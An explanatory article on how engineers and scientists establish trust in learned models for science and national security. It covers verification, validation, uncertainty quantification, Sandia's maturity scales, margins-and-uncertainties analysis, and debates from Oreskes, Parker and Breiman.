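# Verification, validation and causal reasoning in the assurance of AI for science and national security

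## What assurance, verification and validation mean

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify relying on a system for a stated use. Engineers have long sought it for reactors and aircraft, and for the computer simulations that help to design them. National laboratories and security agencies now also seek it for learned models, whose behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from written equations. They use these models to choose experiments, stand in for slow simulations and flag possible threats.

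For example, a laboratory might study fusion by firing lasers at a small capsule of fuel. Full-power shots are few and expensive, and the director must decide whether to spend one on a new design. A model that has compared thousands of candidates ranks this design well above anything the laboratory has fired. The model's average accuracy on past shots is not enough to justify the shot, because the design is attractive for being unlike them. Searching thousands of designs also tends to select ones whose yield the model overestimates. The director needs to know how far off the predicted yield may be for this capsule, and whether the patterns in the earlier shots still hold for it.

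An officer at a border crossing or the gate of a nuclear site has less time. Suppose a model that analyses radiation detector readings has raised an alarm on a lorry. Holding the lorry would delay it for hours, but letting a real source through could do far more harm. The officer needs to know what share of such alarms are real and how often the model misses a source, given this detector, this kind of cargo and perhaps a smuggler who has shielded the source. There are few real cases from which to measure those rates. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses the term "high regret" for applications in which a faulty decision can endanger people or cost a great deal.

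### Checking the equations and checking the world

Much of the vocabulary for these questions comes from physics simulation, in which a program approximately solves equations, such as those for heat flow. Verification is checking whether the program solves the equations correctly. A National Academies committee that studied the subject in 2012 divided this work into code verification, which means running problems with known answers to find mistakes in the program, and solution verification, which means estimating the numerical error in the particular result someone wants to use. Validation is determining how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) quotes the engineer Patrick Roache's summary: "Verification deals with mathematics; validation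 deals with physics." Verification has to come first because a programming mistake may offset a wrong physical assumption and make the simulation agree well with an experiment.

The intended use matters because a model can predict one quantity well and another poorly. A simulation may be accurate about the average stress in a component but not the maximum, and components break where stress is highest. The accuracy required also depends on the use. Oberkampf and his co-authors would leave the judgement of whether a model is accurate enough out of the definition, so that validation means only measuring the gap between model and experiment. They understand the US Defense Department's definition to also include adequacy for the application. The wider definition suits decision-makers better, because they need to know whether the model is adequate as well as how large the gap is.

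Calibration to measurements means adjusting unknown quantities in a model until its output fits observations. It is easy to mistake for validation, because both compare a model with data. But a model with enough adjustable quantities can fit a set of measurements for the wrong reasons, and Oberkampf and colleagues do not accept a good fit after tuning as a starting point for predictions far from the data. (Forecasters use "calibration" for something else, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: rain should fall on about 70% of the days that had a 70% forecast.)

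Learned models need training as well as calibration. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. During training, a neural network learns from simulations how the thickness of the ice and the friction beneath it determine the glacier's speed. This sets the network's internal weights. The weights then stay fixed during calibration, which is a search for the friction that best explains the speeds glaciologists have measured.

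Uncertainty quantification estimates how wrong a prediction may be and what causes the error. In a simulation, the causes include uncertain inputs, numerical error, natural variability and differences between the model and reality. Jakeman and colleagues note that learned models add error from finite and possibly noisy training data, and from training procedures that settle on imperfect solutions. Many of the learned models in laboratories are surrogates, fast models that stand in for a slow simulation. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that a surrogate adds its own uncertainty. Engineers can measure a surrogate's error relative to the simulation by running the simulation a few more times, but these runs don't show how much the simulation itself differs from reality.

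### A 60-metre tower and a 100-metre drop

The National Academies committee illustrates most of these terms with a bowling ball. Somebody wants to know how long the ball takes to fall 100 metres, but the only tower is 60 metres high. The model is

t = √(2h/g)

where t is the drop time, h the height and g the acceleration due to gravity, which the committee pretends is unknown except that it lies between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. Experimenters time drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, with a standard error of 0.1 seconds on each. Fitting g to those five times is calibration. Predicting the drop from 60 metres and then measuring it is validation, and the model passes. For 100 metres it gives about 4.5 seconds, and the remaining uncertainty in g works out at roughly 0.16 seconds either way, at 95% confidence.

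The validation domain is the range of conditions in which a model has been compared with measurements, which here ends at 60 metres. The application domain is the range in which the model will be used, here 100 metres. The margin of 0.16 seconds depends on the equation still holding at that height. It very nearly does for a bowling ball, but not for a basketball. By a standard drag calculation, air resistance delays a basketball dropped from 10 metres by about a twentieth of a second, which is too little for the timing to detect, and one dropped from 100 metres by more than a second and a half. Even for the bowling ball, the National Academies committee concludes that the confidence one should have at 100 metres is "hard to quantify in any formal manner".

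Suppose that an analyst who knows no physics fits a straight line to the five drop times. Leaving measurement error aside, the line passes within a tenth of a second of each one, so the measurements are hardly enough to distinguish it from the true law. At 60 metres the line is off by 0.2 seconds, and at 100 metres by more than 0.9. A straight line is one of the simplest learned models. A neural network would follow the curve more closely between 10 and 50 metres, but the data would not determine its prediction at 100.

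Machine-learning researchers call this problem distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. With one variable, a value outside the range of the earlier data is easy to spot. But scientific problems often have many variables, and the committee observes that virtually any new case then falls outside the region enclosed by a finite set of observations. A case can therefore be new even though no single reading looks unusual. Shift can also come from noise, biased data, unknown transformations and deliberate corruption by an adversary, all of which Lawrence Livermore lists as real-world variations.

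### Two clashes of vocabulary

In machine learning, a "validation set" is a portion of the data that developers hold back from training and use to compare versions of a model and choose its settings. If the 30-metre drop is held back and the straight line is fitted to the other four, the line misses by about a tenth of a second. That small error is a fair measure of accuracy on more data of the same kind, but it has no bearing on accuracy at 100 metres. Jakeman and colleagues distinguish cross-validation, in which developers hold back different portions of the data in turn, from validation in the engineering sense. Cross-validation estimates accuracy on data like the training data, whereas engineering validation uses independent observations to judge whether the model is acceptable for a particular purpose. An engineer may therefore misunderstand a developer who truthfully calls a model "validated"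 in the machine-learning sense.

"Verification" is also ambiguous. Verifying a simulation code means gathering evidence that it works by running it on cases with known solutions. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program or network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Oberkampf and colleagues thought in 2003 that rigorous proofs of correctness were unlikely ever to exist for physics codes, and in practice they treated a code as verified if a serious search had found no proof that it was wrong. Tests can miss an input that causes a failure, while a proof covers every input in its set but establishes only the stated property. For example, an engineer might prove that no small disturbance of a detector reading can switch off an alarm, but still not know whether the alarm was right.

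### Chance and ignorance

The same probability can describe two different situations. The National Academies committee imagines a weapon with a 10% chance of failure. In one version, the factory turns out 10% duds at random. In the other, the design rests on speculative science that nobody can test. Experts put the chance that the science is wrong at 10%, and if it is wrong, no weapon works. Any one weapon has a 10% chance of failing in either version, but the chance that two weapons both fail is 1 in 100 in the first and 1 in 10 in the second. In a stockpile of a hundred, the expected number of failures is ten in both versions, but total failure is practically impossible in the first and has a 10% chance in the second.

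Engineers call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from inherent randomness, like the factory's duds, and epistemic when it comes from ignorance, which more knowledge can reduce. One test firing would settle whether the speculative science is right, but firing one weapon from the careless factory would reveal almost nothing about the next. The distinction also applies to software. If an agency installs the same detection model at fifty crossings, any blind spot in the model is present at all fifty. An error rate averaged over past cases does not show whether the errors are scattered or come from a shared blind spot.

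Oberkampf and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty dominates when a prediction reaches far beyond the validation domain, because the main question is then which physical processes are at work there.

### Why decisions fall where data are thin

According to Oberkampf and colleagues, the validation domain covers the whole application domain in the vast majority of modern engineering design. It covers only part of it in cases such as the crash response of a new car structure or the entry of a probe into another planet's atmosphere. They see no overlap between the two domains for many high-consequence systems, because nobody can run experiments under closely related conditions. Their examples of systems that cannot be fully tested physically include a failing reactor containment building and a nuclear weapon in a transport accident.

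Data are scarcest for a model's intended application, partly because people often build models when experiments would be expensive or unsafe. In the glacier example, simple test problems with known answers supply plenty of data for verification. Calibration uses measured surface speeds. Validation uses a scarcer record, the last decade's movement of the line where the ice lifts off the ground and begins to float. The application is to predict the change in the glacier's mass by 2100, for which no data exist.

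Detecting hidden nuclear tests poses the same problem, because nobody can assemble a large collection of confirmed examples. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, set off a chemical explosion in a tunnel in Nevada to validate models and refine detection algorithms. According to NNSA (2026), the experiment was aimed mainly at detecting "decoupled" tests, in which a country detonates a device inside a large underground chamber to muffle the seismic signal. US officials say that China carried out such a test in June 2020. The agency measures a chemical explosion in rock it has studied, then relies on models to extrapolate the result to a nuclear explosion in unfamiliar rock.

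The United States came to depend on this kind of inference when it stopped its nuclear explosive tests. The last of its 1,054 tests, Divider, took place on 23 September 1992 (Hruby, 2022, *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby commemorates the 30th anniversary*). A nine-month moratorium followed, which President Clinton extended. Full-scale tests had been weapons designers' validation experiments, and under the moratorium they could no longer test in the application domain. Physics Today's *the big science of stockpile stewardship* describes how the laboratories shifted from confidence based on explosive tests to "science-based validated simulation", backed by experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Webster and Nicholas, writing for Los Alamos National Laboratory, credit the moratorium with a revolution in high-performance computing. In October 2025, President Trump announced that testing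 would resume "on an equal basis" with other countries (Axios, 2025, *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs*). The Foreign Service Journal's spring 2026 issue noted that the country had still conducted no nuclear explosive test since 1992.

Laboratories already had these habits when they began using learned models. In 2019 more than 1,000 scientists and engineers attended four town halls on AI, and the resulting report, Argonne National Laboratory's *AI for Science* (2020), listed assurance among three grand challenges for the foundations of the field. It defined assurance as the question of whether developers have built, trained and fielded a model so that it is "appropriate for its intended use". This is broader than validation, since it includes robustness to adversaries, reproducibility, uncertainty quantification, explanation, and whether the training data contain spurious correlations.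 The report also noted that training data may be scarce in the most complex and consequential applications, and said validation should establish whether a model makes "the right decision for the right reason". The straight line on the tower would fail that requirement at every height, even where its answers are good.

A successor, Argonne National Laboratory's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, extended the agenda to security and gave the NNSA its own chapter. More recently, a National Academies report on foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) called for validation that goes beyond comparing a model with simulations and also tests it with controllers or optimisers in the loop.

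### Four views of what is enough

These reports agree that somebody must justify reliance on a learned model, but researchers and engineers disagree about what would justify it. Engineers with a background in simulation want learned models to pass the checks built for physics codes, with the evidence graded by maturity. Others hold that accuracy on new cases is enough, even if nobody can explain how the model achieves it. Specialists in safety-critical systems ask for formal proof or for an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to its evidence and addresses known objections. Researchers in causal inference argue that a model can be trusted under new conditions only if it represents cause and effect, and so can be used to predict the effect of an intervention, such as an operator turning a dial, or to answer a counterfactual question about what would have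 happened otherwise.

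## The view that learned models should pass the checks built for physics simulations

Sandia National Laboratories does much of the engineering for US nuclear weapons, and its analysts have long had to establish how far to trust simulations of events that nobody can test in full. Some of them see learned models as another case of this problem. Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, lists what sets Sandia's uses of AI apart from those of industry: the data are often sparse, the answers lie outside the range of the data, an adversary may interfere, and a wrong answer can do serious harm. Over more than twenty years of working with limited data, simulation analysts at the weapons laboratories have developed ways to record what they checked and how far a decision can rely on it. Acquesta proposes applying these methods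 to learned models, starting with those that replace or correct part of a physics simulation, because the two kinds of model then do the same job.

Jakeman, who works at Sandia, and colleagues add that learned models and physics simulations differ mainly in how people build them, and that a learned model may pick up relationships that are not causal. Once a model of either kind is built, analysts use it in much the same way, calibrating it to the system at hand and running it under new conditions. A mistake at any step can spoil the prediction, so each step needs its own check.

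The NNSA has adopted a cautious form of this view. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan to combine the agency's existing verification and validation with newer work on bias and explanation. Until researchers have done that, the plan would restrict AI in high-consequence decisions to validated solutions or workflows with a human in the loop.

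### Scoring the evidence

Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, proposed the scoring table that Sandia now wants to adapt. They had heard colleagues claim that a simulation must predict better because it contained more detailed physics, or that a particular scientist's results were beyond doubt. They had learned from experience with reactors and nuclear waste stores that a prediction depends on several kinds of work, and that no individual can do a large analysis alone.

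The table by Oberkampf and colleagues has six elements, and assessors score each from 0 to 3. At level 0, analysts rely on personal judgement and have assessed little or nothing. Level 1 requires some informal assessment and level 2 some formal assessment. At level 3 the assessment is formal throughout, and independent reviewers have examined essentially all of it. Oberkampf and colleagues consider level 0 good enough for a first look at an idea. They reserve level 3 for decisions, such as certifying a weapon, that rest mainly on simulation because complete test data do not exist. The table below gives the two ends of the scale and the counterparts that Acquesta proposes for learned models.

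| Element | Level 0 | Level 3 | Counterpart for a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | Little likeness to the real system | Every component modelled as built, down to gaps and fasteners | How well the training data represent the system |
| Physics and materials | Unknown or purely empirical relationships | Physics-based throughout, with little tuning and a sound basis for extrapolation | Respect for what experts know about the domain |
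| Code verification | Minimal testing | All important algorithms tested for their order of accuracy | Evaluation of code and solution together |
| Solution verification | Numerical error unknown or large | Numerical error small on all important outputs | Covered by the row above; explainability becomes a new element |
| Validation | Few comparisons with measurements | Measured accuracy on all important outputs, in conditions relevant to the use | Carried over |
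| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Single runs with fixed inputs | Chance and ignorance treated separately and thoroughly | Carried over |

A network fitted to data alone could not score above 0 on the original physics row, because Oberkampf and colleagues assigned that level to models that are "fully empirical". The new row removes this limit. Acquesta's reason is that laboratories also apply learned models to problems where physical principles are not the only thing worth preserving. But level 3 of the original row also included a requirement for a sound physical basis for extrapolation, and it is unclear whether the new row keeps it. The director choosing a fusion capsule unlike any yet fired would want it kept, because the model's predictions for that capsule would be extrapolations.

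Verification is also difficult to apply to learned models. In an earlier Sandia presentation, *Scientific ML for National Security*, Oldfield (2023) suggested that the field might want a different word for it, because a learned model does not start from equations that a program could solve correctly or incorrectly.

Users commonly misread a rising score as rising accuracy. Oberkampf and colleagues give the example of a project that scores 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the six elements. The team then runs many simulations with varied inputs and finds that the strength of the welded joints has a large effect on the result. This raises the last score to 1. The predictions are no more accurate, but the decision-maker now knows that weld strength matters. Averaging the scores can also mislead, since the project's original average of 0.83 hides two zeros. The 2007 report recommends against combining scores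 at all, but if managers insist on a summary, it recommends showing the minimum and maximum beside the average.

The scores are also opinions. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, call the table "an expert elicitation tool". Oberkampf and colleagues expect accuracy usually to improve as scores rise. A laboratory could test this by comparing its old scores with errors found later. If higher scores went with smaller errors, that would do more to justify the scale than any further refinement of its levels.

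Sandia National Laboratories has tried the approach on learned models. *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes a project on a classifier for signals that engineers record while operating stockpile components without destroying them. The team set out to separate aleatory uncertainty, such as measurement noise, from epistemic uncertainty about the model. Acquesta's own example is an epidemic model in which a neural network learns what the standard equations leave out. The correction may bring the model closer to reality, but analysts then have to account for uncertainty in the network's weights, architecture and training as well as in the original equations.

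### Newer scales for AI

Other Sandia researchers have written scales meant for AI from the start. In *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems*, Steinmetz (2024) designed one for nuclear nonproliferation research, with four levels and seven dimensions: performance quantification, robustness, bias, transparency, security, safety and usability. Unlike the 2007 table, it has a row for security, which matters a great deal when a state may be trying to deceive an inspector, but none for verification. Some of the evidence must also come from users rather than developers. A system reaches the top level for transparency when people have an accurate mental model of it, which an assessor could not establish by reading test records.

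*Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess systems that sense and act in the physical world, such as a network of cameras and radars that detects drones. Each desirable property is scored at each stage of a system's life, from requirements to monitoring in use. The paper's illustrative scale for robustness starts with informal testing and moves up through documented scenarios, systematic tests with measured limits, and statistical guarantees. Level 5, the top of this Sandia scale, requires mathematical proof, which is the formal-methods specialists' standard.

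In Darling and colleagues' work on drone detection, the model was more often wrong when its measured uncertainty was high, so an operator could ask for a human check in those cases. But they do not yet know how to turn "high uncertainty in forested terrain at dusk" into a robustness score, or how to make a given level on one property comparable with the same level on another. Levels are even harder to compare between scales. Level 3 is the top of the 2007 table and requires independent review. For robustness on Steinmetz's scale, level 3 means measurements on more than one dimension, and on Darling and colleagues' scale it is two levels below the top. An agency that receives a "level 3" system needs to ask which scale the supplier used.

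### Testing a program against an invented answer

Code verification is among the strictest checks on a simulation. A typical code divides space into a grid and solves the equations approximately at the grid points. The error shrinks as the grid becomes finer, and numerical theory often predicts how fast. To measure the error, a tester needs an exact solution, which is seldom known for the equations people most want to simulate. In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester therefore chooses a solution first and then alters the problem to fit it.

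Take a metal rod that conducts heat better as it gets hotter. In suitable units, its steady temperature T at position x obeys

−d/dx [(1 + T) dT/dx] = s(x)

where s is the heat supplied at each point. The tester picks any smooth temperature, say T = x². The expression in brackets is then (1 + x²) × 2x, or 2x + 2x³, and minus its derivative is −(2 + 6x²). If the tester enters −(2 + 6x²) as the heat supply and fixes the two ends of the rod at the matching temperatures, the exact answer is x². Nobody needs to simulate a rod that loses heat in this way, but the program solves it with the same lines of code that it would use for a real one.

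The tester then runs the program on finer and finer grids. With grid spacing h, the error is roughly C × hᵖ, where C is a constant and p is the order of accuracy. If halving the spacing cuts the error from 0.08 to 0.02, a factor of four, or 2², the order is 2. If the error falls only to 0.04, the order is 1, and a code designed to be second-order has a fault, unless the grids are still too coarse for the true rate to appear. Measuring the rate can reveal this fault even though an error of 0.04 might look acceptable by itself.

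Salari and Knupp report in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that the method can find any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. They also ran blind tests to learn which mistakes it misses. In *Verification of Euler/Navier-Stokes codes using the method of manufactured solutions*, Roy, Nelson and colleagues (2004) applied it to two fluid-flow codes that are second-order accurate in theory.

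### What to do when there is no known rate

A neural network seldom has a convergence rate to test against, and Jakeman and colleagues give several reasons. Mathematicians have derived rates for networks only for particular classes of problem. There is also no agreed way to refine a network. The developer of a physics simulation can halve the grid spacing, but a developer who doubles a network's training data must also decide how much wider or deeper to make the network. Finally, training can settle on a mediocre solution, so the error often stops falling however much data the developer adds. The developer then can't tell whether the program has a bug or the training has stalled.

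A well-known theorem states that a large enough network can approximate practically any continuous function. Acquesta points out that this is not enough in practice. The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but training may not find them.

Some learned models have suitable theory, including Gaussian processes, which predict by weighting nearby data points, and certain polynomial methods. For the rest, Jakeman and colleagues propose substitute checks. They recommend that developers retrain the model on different samples of data, then with different random seeds and starting weights, and report how much the error varies in each case. They also recommend plotting the error against the amount of data, even where no theory predicts the curve's shape. In the closest equivalent to a manufactured solution, developers give a network random weights and use it to generate artificial data, so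 they know the right answer. They then check whether training on those data recovers the same weights or predictions.

For solution verification, developers would repeat these tests on realistic benchmarks. They now usually report only accuracy on held-out data. Jakeman and colleagues find this insufficient because it does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger model.

These substitutes are useful, but most are weaker than the original checks. A second-order code that converges at first order has failed, regardless of who judges it. Retraining a network ten times produces a spread of errors, and someone must decide how much spread is too much. The ten networks might also agree closely because they share a fault in the data or the program.

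### Sixteen recommendations and one glacier

The substitute tests are among sixteen recommendations that Jakeman and colleagues group under four purposes. They illustrate several of the recommendations using the Humboldt Glacier as an example.

Four recommendations are about defining the problem: the model's purpose, the conditions in which it will be checked and used, the outputs that matter, and its structure. An analyst who only wants to know the risk from rising seas can concentrate on how much ice the glacier will lose. A glaciologist who wants to explain how ice breaks off at the front needs a more elaborate model that gives the full pattern of thickness and speed.

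Two recommendations cover verification. After the simple test problems, the glacier modellers would move on to an established set of more realistic ice-sheet benchmarks.

For validation, Jakeman and colleagues recommend calibrating the model with probabilities, validating it against the needs of its purpose, and quantifying the uncertainty of its final prediction. In a glacier model, many different patterns of friction under the ice could explain the observed surface speeds. A single best fit would conceal this, so they recommend Bayesian calibration, which yields a range of plausible patterns, each with a probability. The analyst then runs the model to 2100 with many of these patterns. Even if the model passes the validation test on the glacier's recent retreat, whether to accept it depends on the uncertainty in its forecast for 2100. The people who will use the forecast have to set the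 limit on that uncertainty, and might, for example, require a precision of 1% of the predicted mean. Jakeman and colleagues acknowledge that such criteria are subjective.

The remaining seven recommendations apply throughout a project. Developers should document where the data came from, how they processed them and how they chose the model's settings. They should measure the model's sensitivity to training choices, test the software, make the work reproducible, compare the model with alternatives, and explain how it reaches its predictions. The surveys that Jakeman and colleagues cite suggest that much of this is not common practice. In one, 79% of 76 papers claiming that machine learning beat standard methods for fluid equations had compared it with a weak baseline. In another, covering more than 140 highly cited environmental papers, fewer than half reported any search for good settings,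 whether formal or by trial and error.

### The list in use

A paper from May 2026 provides a test of the list. In *Enabling Real-Time Training of a Wildfire-to-Smoke Map with Multilinear Operators*, Morrow, Crockett and colleagues (2026), including Jakeman, built a surrogate that predicts where smoke from a large fire will spread in the Upper Rio Grande Watershed. They trained and tested it on 7,339 snapshots from a simulation that couples fire and weather. The simulation took about 11 minutes on 20 processor cores to produce each snapshot, while the surrogate needs less than a thousandth of a second. On fires held back from training, the area where predicted and simulated smoke overlapped was 64% of the total area covered by either. The closest earlier model scored 15%, though on a different fire, in Australia.

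In an appendix, Morrow and colleagues go through the sixteen recommendations one by one, ticking fifteen and marking probabilistic calibration as not applicable because their task involved no unknown inputs to infer from observations. They tick validation, citing the results on simulated fires, although they state plainly that they checked the surrogate only against the simulation and not against real smoke. Jakeman and colleagues define validation as requiring independent observations, so what the paper reports is closer to verification. A reader who only counted ticks would miss this, but the references in the appendix make it quick to find, which is a point in the list's favour.

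In the paper's most revealing test, Morrow and colleagues trained a simpler version of the surrogate on fires in medium drought and tried it on low and high drought. The overlap fell from 61% to about 30%, and they describe the result as "an essentially uninformative classifier". They think this happened because drier fuel gives off more smoke and the surrogate receives no information about moisture. Their remedy is to train on every drought scenario they intend to study. That works for a planning exercise, where they choose the scenarios, but real weather may not match any of them.

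### Margins and uncertainties

Checks like these estimate error, and a decision-maker needs to know whether the error is small enough. For the US nuclear stockpile, the weapons laboratories address this question with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, which they began using in 2001. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the NNSA had endorsed it as its principal method for assessing and certifying the stockpile. Eardley (2005), a study for the NNSA, traces the need for the method to the moratorium on nuclear tests.

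A National Academies committee that evaluated the method for Congress illustrates it with a detonator that needs 100 ± 5 volts and a firing system that supplies 150 ± 10 volts. The margin is 50 volts and the total uncertainty is 15 volts, so the ratio is 3.3. Simple addition of the uncertainties suits this example, but the committee warns that it may not be valid when they are statistical. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin, 2013), a guide for newcomers at Lawrence Livermore, combines independent uncertainties in quadrature, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. With the same figures, the uncertainty becomes √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2 volts, and the ratio rises to 4.5. Raboin treats a ratio above 3 as a sign of high confidence and one below 2 as a reason to look more closely. The ratio therefore means little unless the analyst also reports how the uncertainties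 were combined.

The same sum shows what a surrogate can cost. Imagine a component with a margin of 30 units and an uncertainty of 20, which gives a ratio of 1.5. To explore more designs, the engineers replace the slow simulation with a surrogate whose error is 25. The combined uncertainty is

√(20² + 25²) ≈ 32.0

and the ratio drops to 30 / 32.0, or about 0.94. The component itself has not changed. If the uncertainties are standard deviations and follow the bell curve, the estimated chance of failure goes from about 7% to about 17%. Engineers can also work backwards. To keep the ratio above 1, they need a surrogate error below √(30² − 20²), or about 22. This gives the developer a target that comes from the decision, which a general demand for "high accuracy" does not.

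The figure of 25 is hard to establish. Combining the errors in quadrature assumes they are independent, but a surrogate may be least accurate at the same extremes where the simulation is least reliable. Adding the errors directly would lower the ratio to 0.67. Raboin also requires analysts to compute the ratio for the worst conditions the weapon might face, which are often "old and cold". An average error over the whole training set may understate the error under those conditions.

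The method has older weaknesses that carry over to learned models. Each ratio covers one failure mode, and Raboin regards an unrecognised failure mode as the most serious gap. The National Academies committee urged the laboratories to expand their use of the method, but found their list of critical thresholds incomplete and noted its reliance on expert judgement. A senior manager at Sandia told the committee that uncertainty quantification was still "a goal at this point, not a reality" ahead of the 2008 assessment. Sandia's case rests on decades of practice, but that practice was unfinished for part of the time.

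### Letting a model earn its role

Written evidence alone is not enough for a model that will control equipment. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) describes staged testing for settings such as fusion control and electricity grids. Engineers first connect the model to a detailed simulator, then run it on the actual control hardware. Next they run it in "shadow mode" at the live facility, logging its outputs without acting on them. They must declare the acceptance criteria in advance and requalify the model after any later change to the data, model, controller or operating range. A model that falls short can return to shadow mode or an advisory role while its developers try to repair it.

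The committee also ties the criteria to risk. For exploratory science, it would accept reproducible results that are consistent with physics. Regulatory uses would need full records of the data and training, along with uncertainty estimates whose coverage has been tested. For real-time control, developers would have to guarantee response times, test how the model behaves under interventions and show that the system fails safely. Oberkampf and colleagues deliberately left requirements out of their scoring, so assessors could use their scheme to establish what evidence exists and the committee's risk tiers to judge whether it is enough. However, the committee was writing about foundation models, and it doubts that the established methods carry over to them directly.

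Shadow mode works best when predictions can soon be checked against outcomes. A plasma controller can collect thousands of these comparisons in a day, while the glacier model would have to run in shadow mode until 2100 before its predictions for that year could be checked.

### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

In a 1994 article in *Science*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, with Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, rejected the terms "verification" and "validation" for models of natural systems. They took verifying a model to mean establishing that it is true, and argued that this is possible only for a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, in which one can know everything relevant. Glaciers and aquifers are open systems that scientists can measure at only a few points. They have to infer the rest and cannot exclude influences that the model omits.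 Agreement with observations can confirm a model only partly, because a different model might fit equally well. Oreskes and her colleagues concluded that such models are most useful for exploring ideas and challenging assumptions, and objected to calling them "validated" in public disputes, where people may take the word to mean true.

This disagreement is partly about words. When engineers verify a code, they make a claim about mathematics inside a computer, which is about as closed as a system can be. The objection to validation is more substantive, and the philosopher Wendy Parker has developed the main reply. She argues that scientists should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it is true, since every model is false in some respect. For example, a glacier model with the wrong ice temperatures might still be adequate for deciding whether a port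 should plan for a higher sea wall. Jakeman and colleagues similarly describe a validated model as acceptable for its purpose "rather than universally correct".

The reply works well when the purpose lies inside the validation domain, because tests can then directly assess whether the model is adequate. It helps much less with a prediction for 2100. Parker herself has stressed that a good fit to past observations may be weak evidence that a climate model is adequate for projecting a different climate. Analysts then need another reason to think that past relationships will continue to hold. A physics simulation provides part of that reason, since ice will still conserve mass in 2100. A model trained only on past data does not provide such a reason by itself.

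The glacier model in the example combines a neural network, which predicts how fast the ice moves, with a conventional solver, which uses those speeds to update the ice's thickness while conserving mass. An analyst can therefore tell which parts of the model rest on physics and which on training data. Jakeman and colleagues report progress in estimating extrapolation error for hybrids of this general kind, which place a doubtful component inside reliable equations. But they say that reliable methods for estimating the error in the structure of purely learned models still require significant research.

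## The view that measured predictive accuracy is enough

People who think measured accuracy is enough have in mind problems like forecasting tomorrow's rain, which anyone can check a day later, rather than the glacier forecast, which nobody can check until 2100. If a forecaster publishes each prediction before the outcome and somebody scores it honestly, a few hundred days of results are enough to judge how far to rely on the model, and nobody needs to know why it works. An engineer with a good record and no explanation would deserve more trust than one with a persuasive explanation and a poor record.

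*Statistical Modeling* (2001), by the statistician Leo Breiman, is the best-known defence of this view. It divided statisticians into two cultures. Most, 98% by Breiman's estimate, assumed that a particular kind of random process had produced their data, such as a straight line plus noise. They estimated its parameters, such as the line's slope, and drew conclusions from them. A small minority treated the process as unknown, looked for any function that predicted the outcome, and judged it by its accuracy on data held back from fitting. Breiman objected that the majority's conclusions were about their model and not about nature, and that the usual checks of fit were poor at detecting a wrong model. When he simulated a problem with seven input variables, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved.

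Breiman had formed this opinion as a consultant. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict Los Angeles smog 12 hours ahead. His team had seven years of data on more than 450 weather variables. They fitted their equations to the first five years and tested them on the last two, but the project failed because the equations gave too many false alarms. In another project for the agency, he built a decision tree to recognise chlorine compounds from their mass spectra. He fitted it to 25,000 compounds, and it was right about 95% of the time on another 5,000. Testing on data not used for fitting helped distinguish the bad predictor from the good one, and nobody had to settle the chemistry of smog first.

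Breiman also thought accuracy was easier to establish than explanation. He trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions. Their test errors were about the same, but each gave a different picture of how the inputs produced the output.

That result also points to a weakness, because networks that agree on the test data may disagree elsewhere, and the test can't show which to believe. David Cox, a statistician whose comments the journal printed with Breiman's paper, accepted that a black box might be best for predictions in situations like those in the data, such as real-time flood forecasting. But he pointed out that people often want predictions for quite different conditions, for example how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. Breiman himself noted that the theory behind his methods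 assumed that every case came independently from the same distribution.

### Checking after training

Particle physicists now rely on models of the kind Breiman's minority favoured. At the Large Hadron Collider, protons collide 40 million times a second. Fully simulating the detector's response to one collision takes 1 to 10 seconds of computing, and an analysis may need a billion or more simulated collisions, which would take a single processor at least 30 years. Learned generators can produce simulated collisions 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

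*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) introduces VERaiPHY, a series of reviews on how to validate learned models in physics. Older statistical methods often came with mathematical guarantees, for example that a 95% interval would contain the true value 95% of the time. Grosso and colleagues consider it increasingly impractical to build such guarantees into models with billions of parameters. They want physicists to test each trained model for the properties its use requires and to establish the conditions under which it has them.

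How strict the tests must be depends on what the model is for. Suppose a classifier picks out 60% of the particle jets that interest a physicist, and a better one would pick out 80%. The physicist needs about a third more data to collect the same number of jets, but the result is still valid if the analysis uses the correct figure of 60%. A generator with a known bias can also be useful if physicists correct it against independent measurements and include the remaining uncertainty in the result. Grosso and colleagues are least strict about exploration, where a model only suggests what to look at and someone then tests the suggestion on fresh data. This assumes that testing a bad suggestion takes few resources, but the director choosing a fusion capsule needs a full-power shot for each test.

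They require rigour when a model's output is part of the statistical claim itself. A generator that misrepresents the background can create a false discovery or hide a real one. A classifier may also learn quirks of the simulation that supplied its training data. It then scores well on simulated test data but fails on real collisions, so standard validation may not catch the problem.

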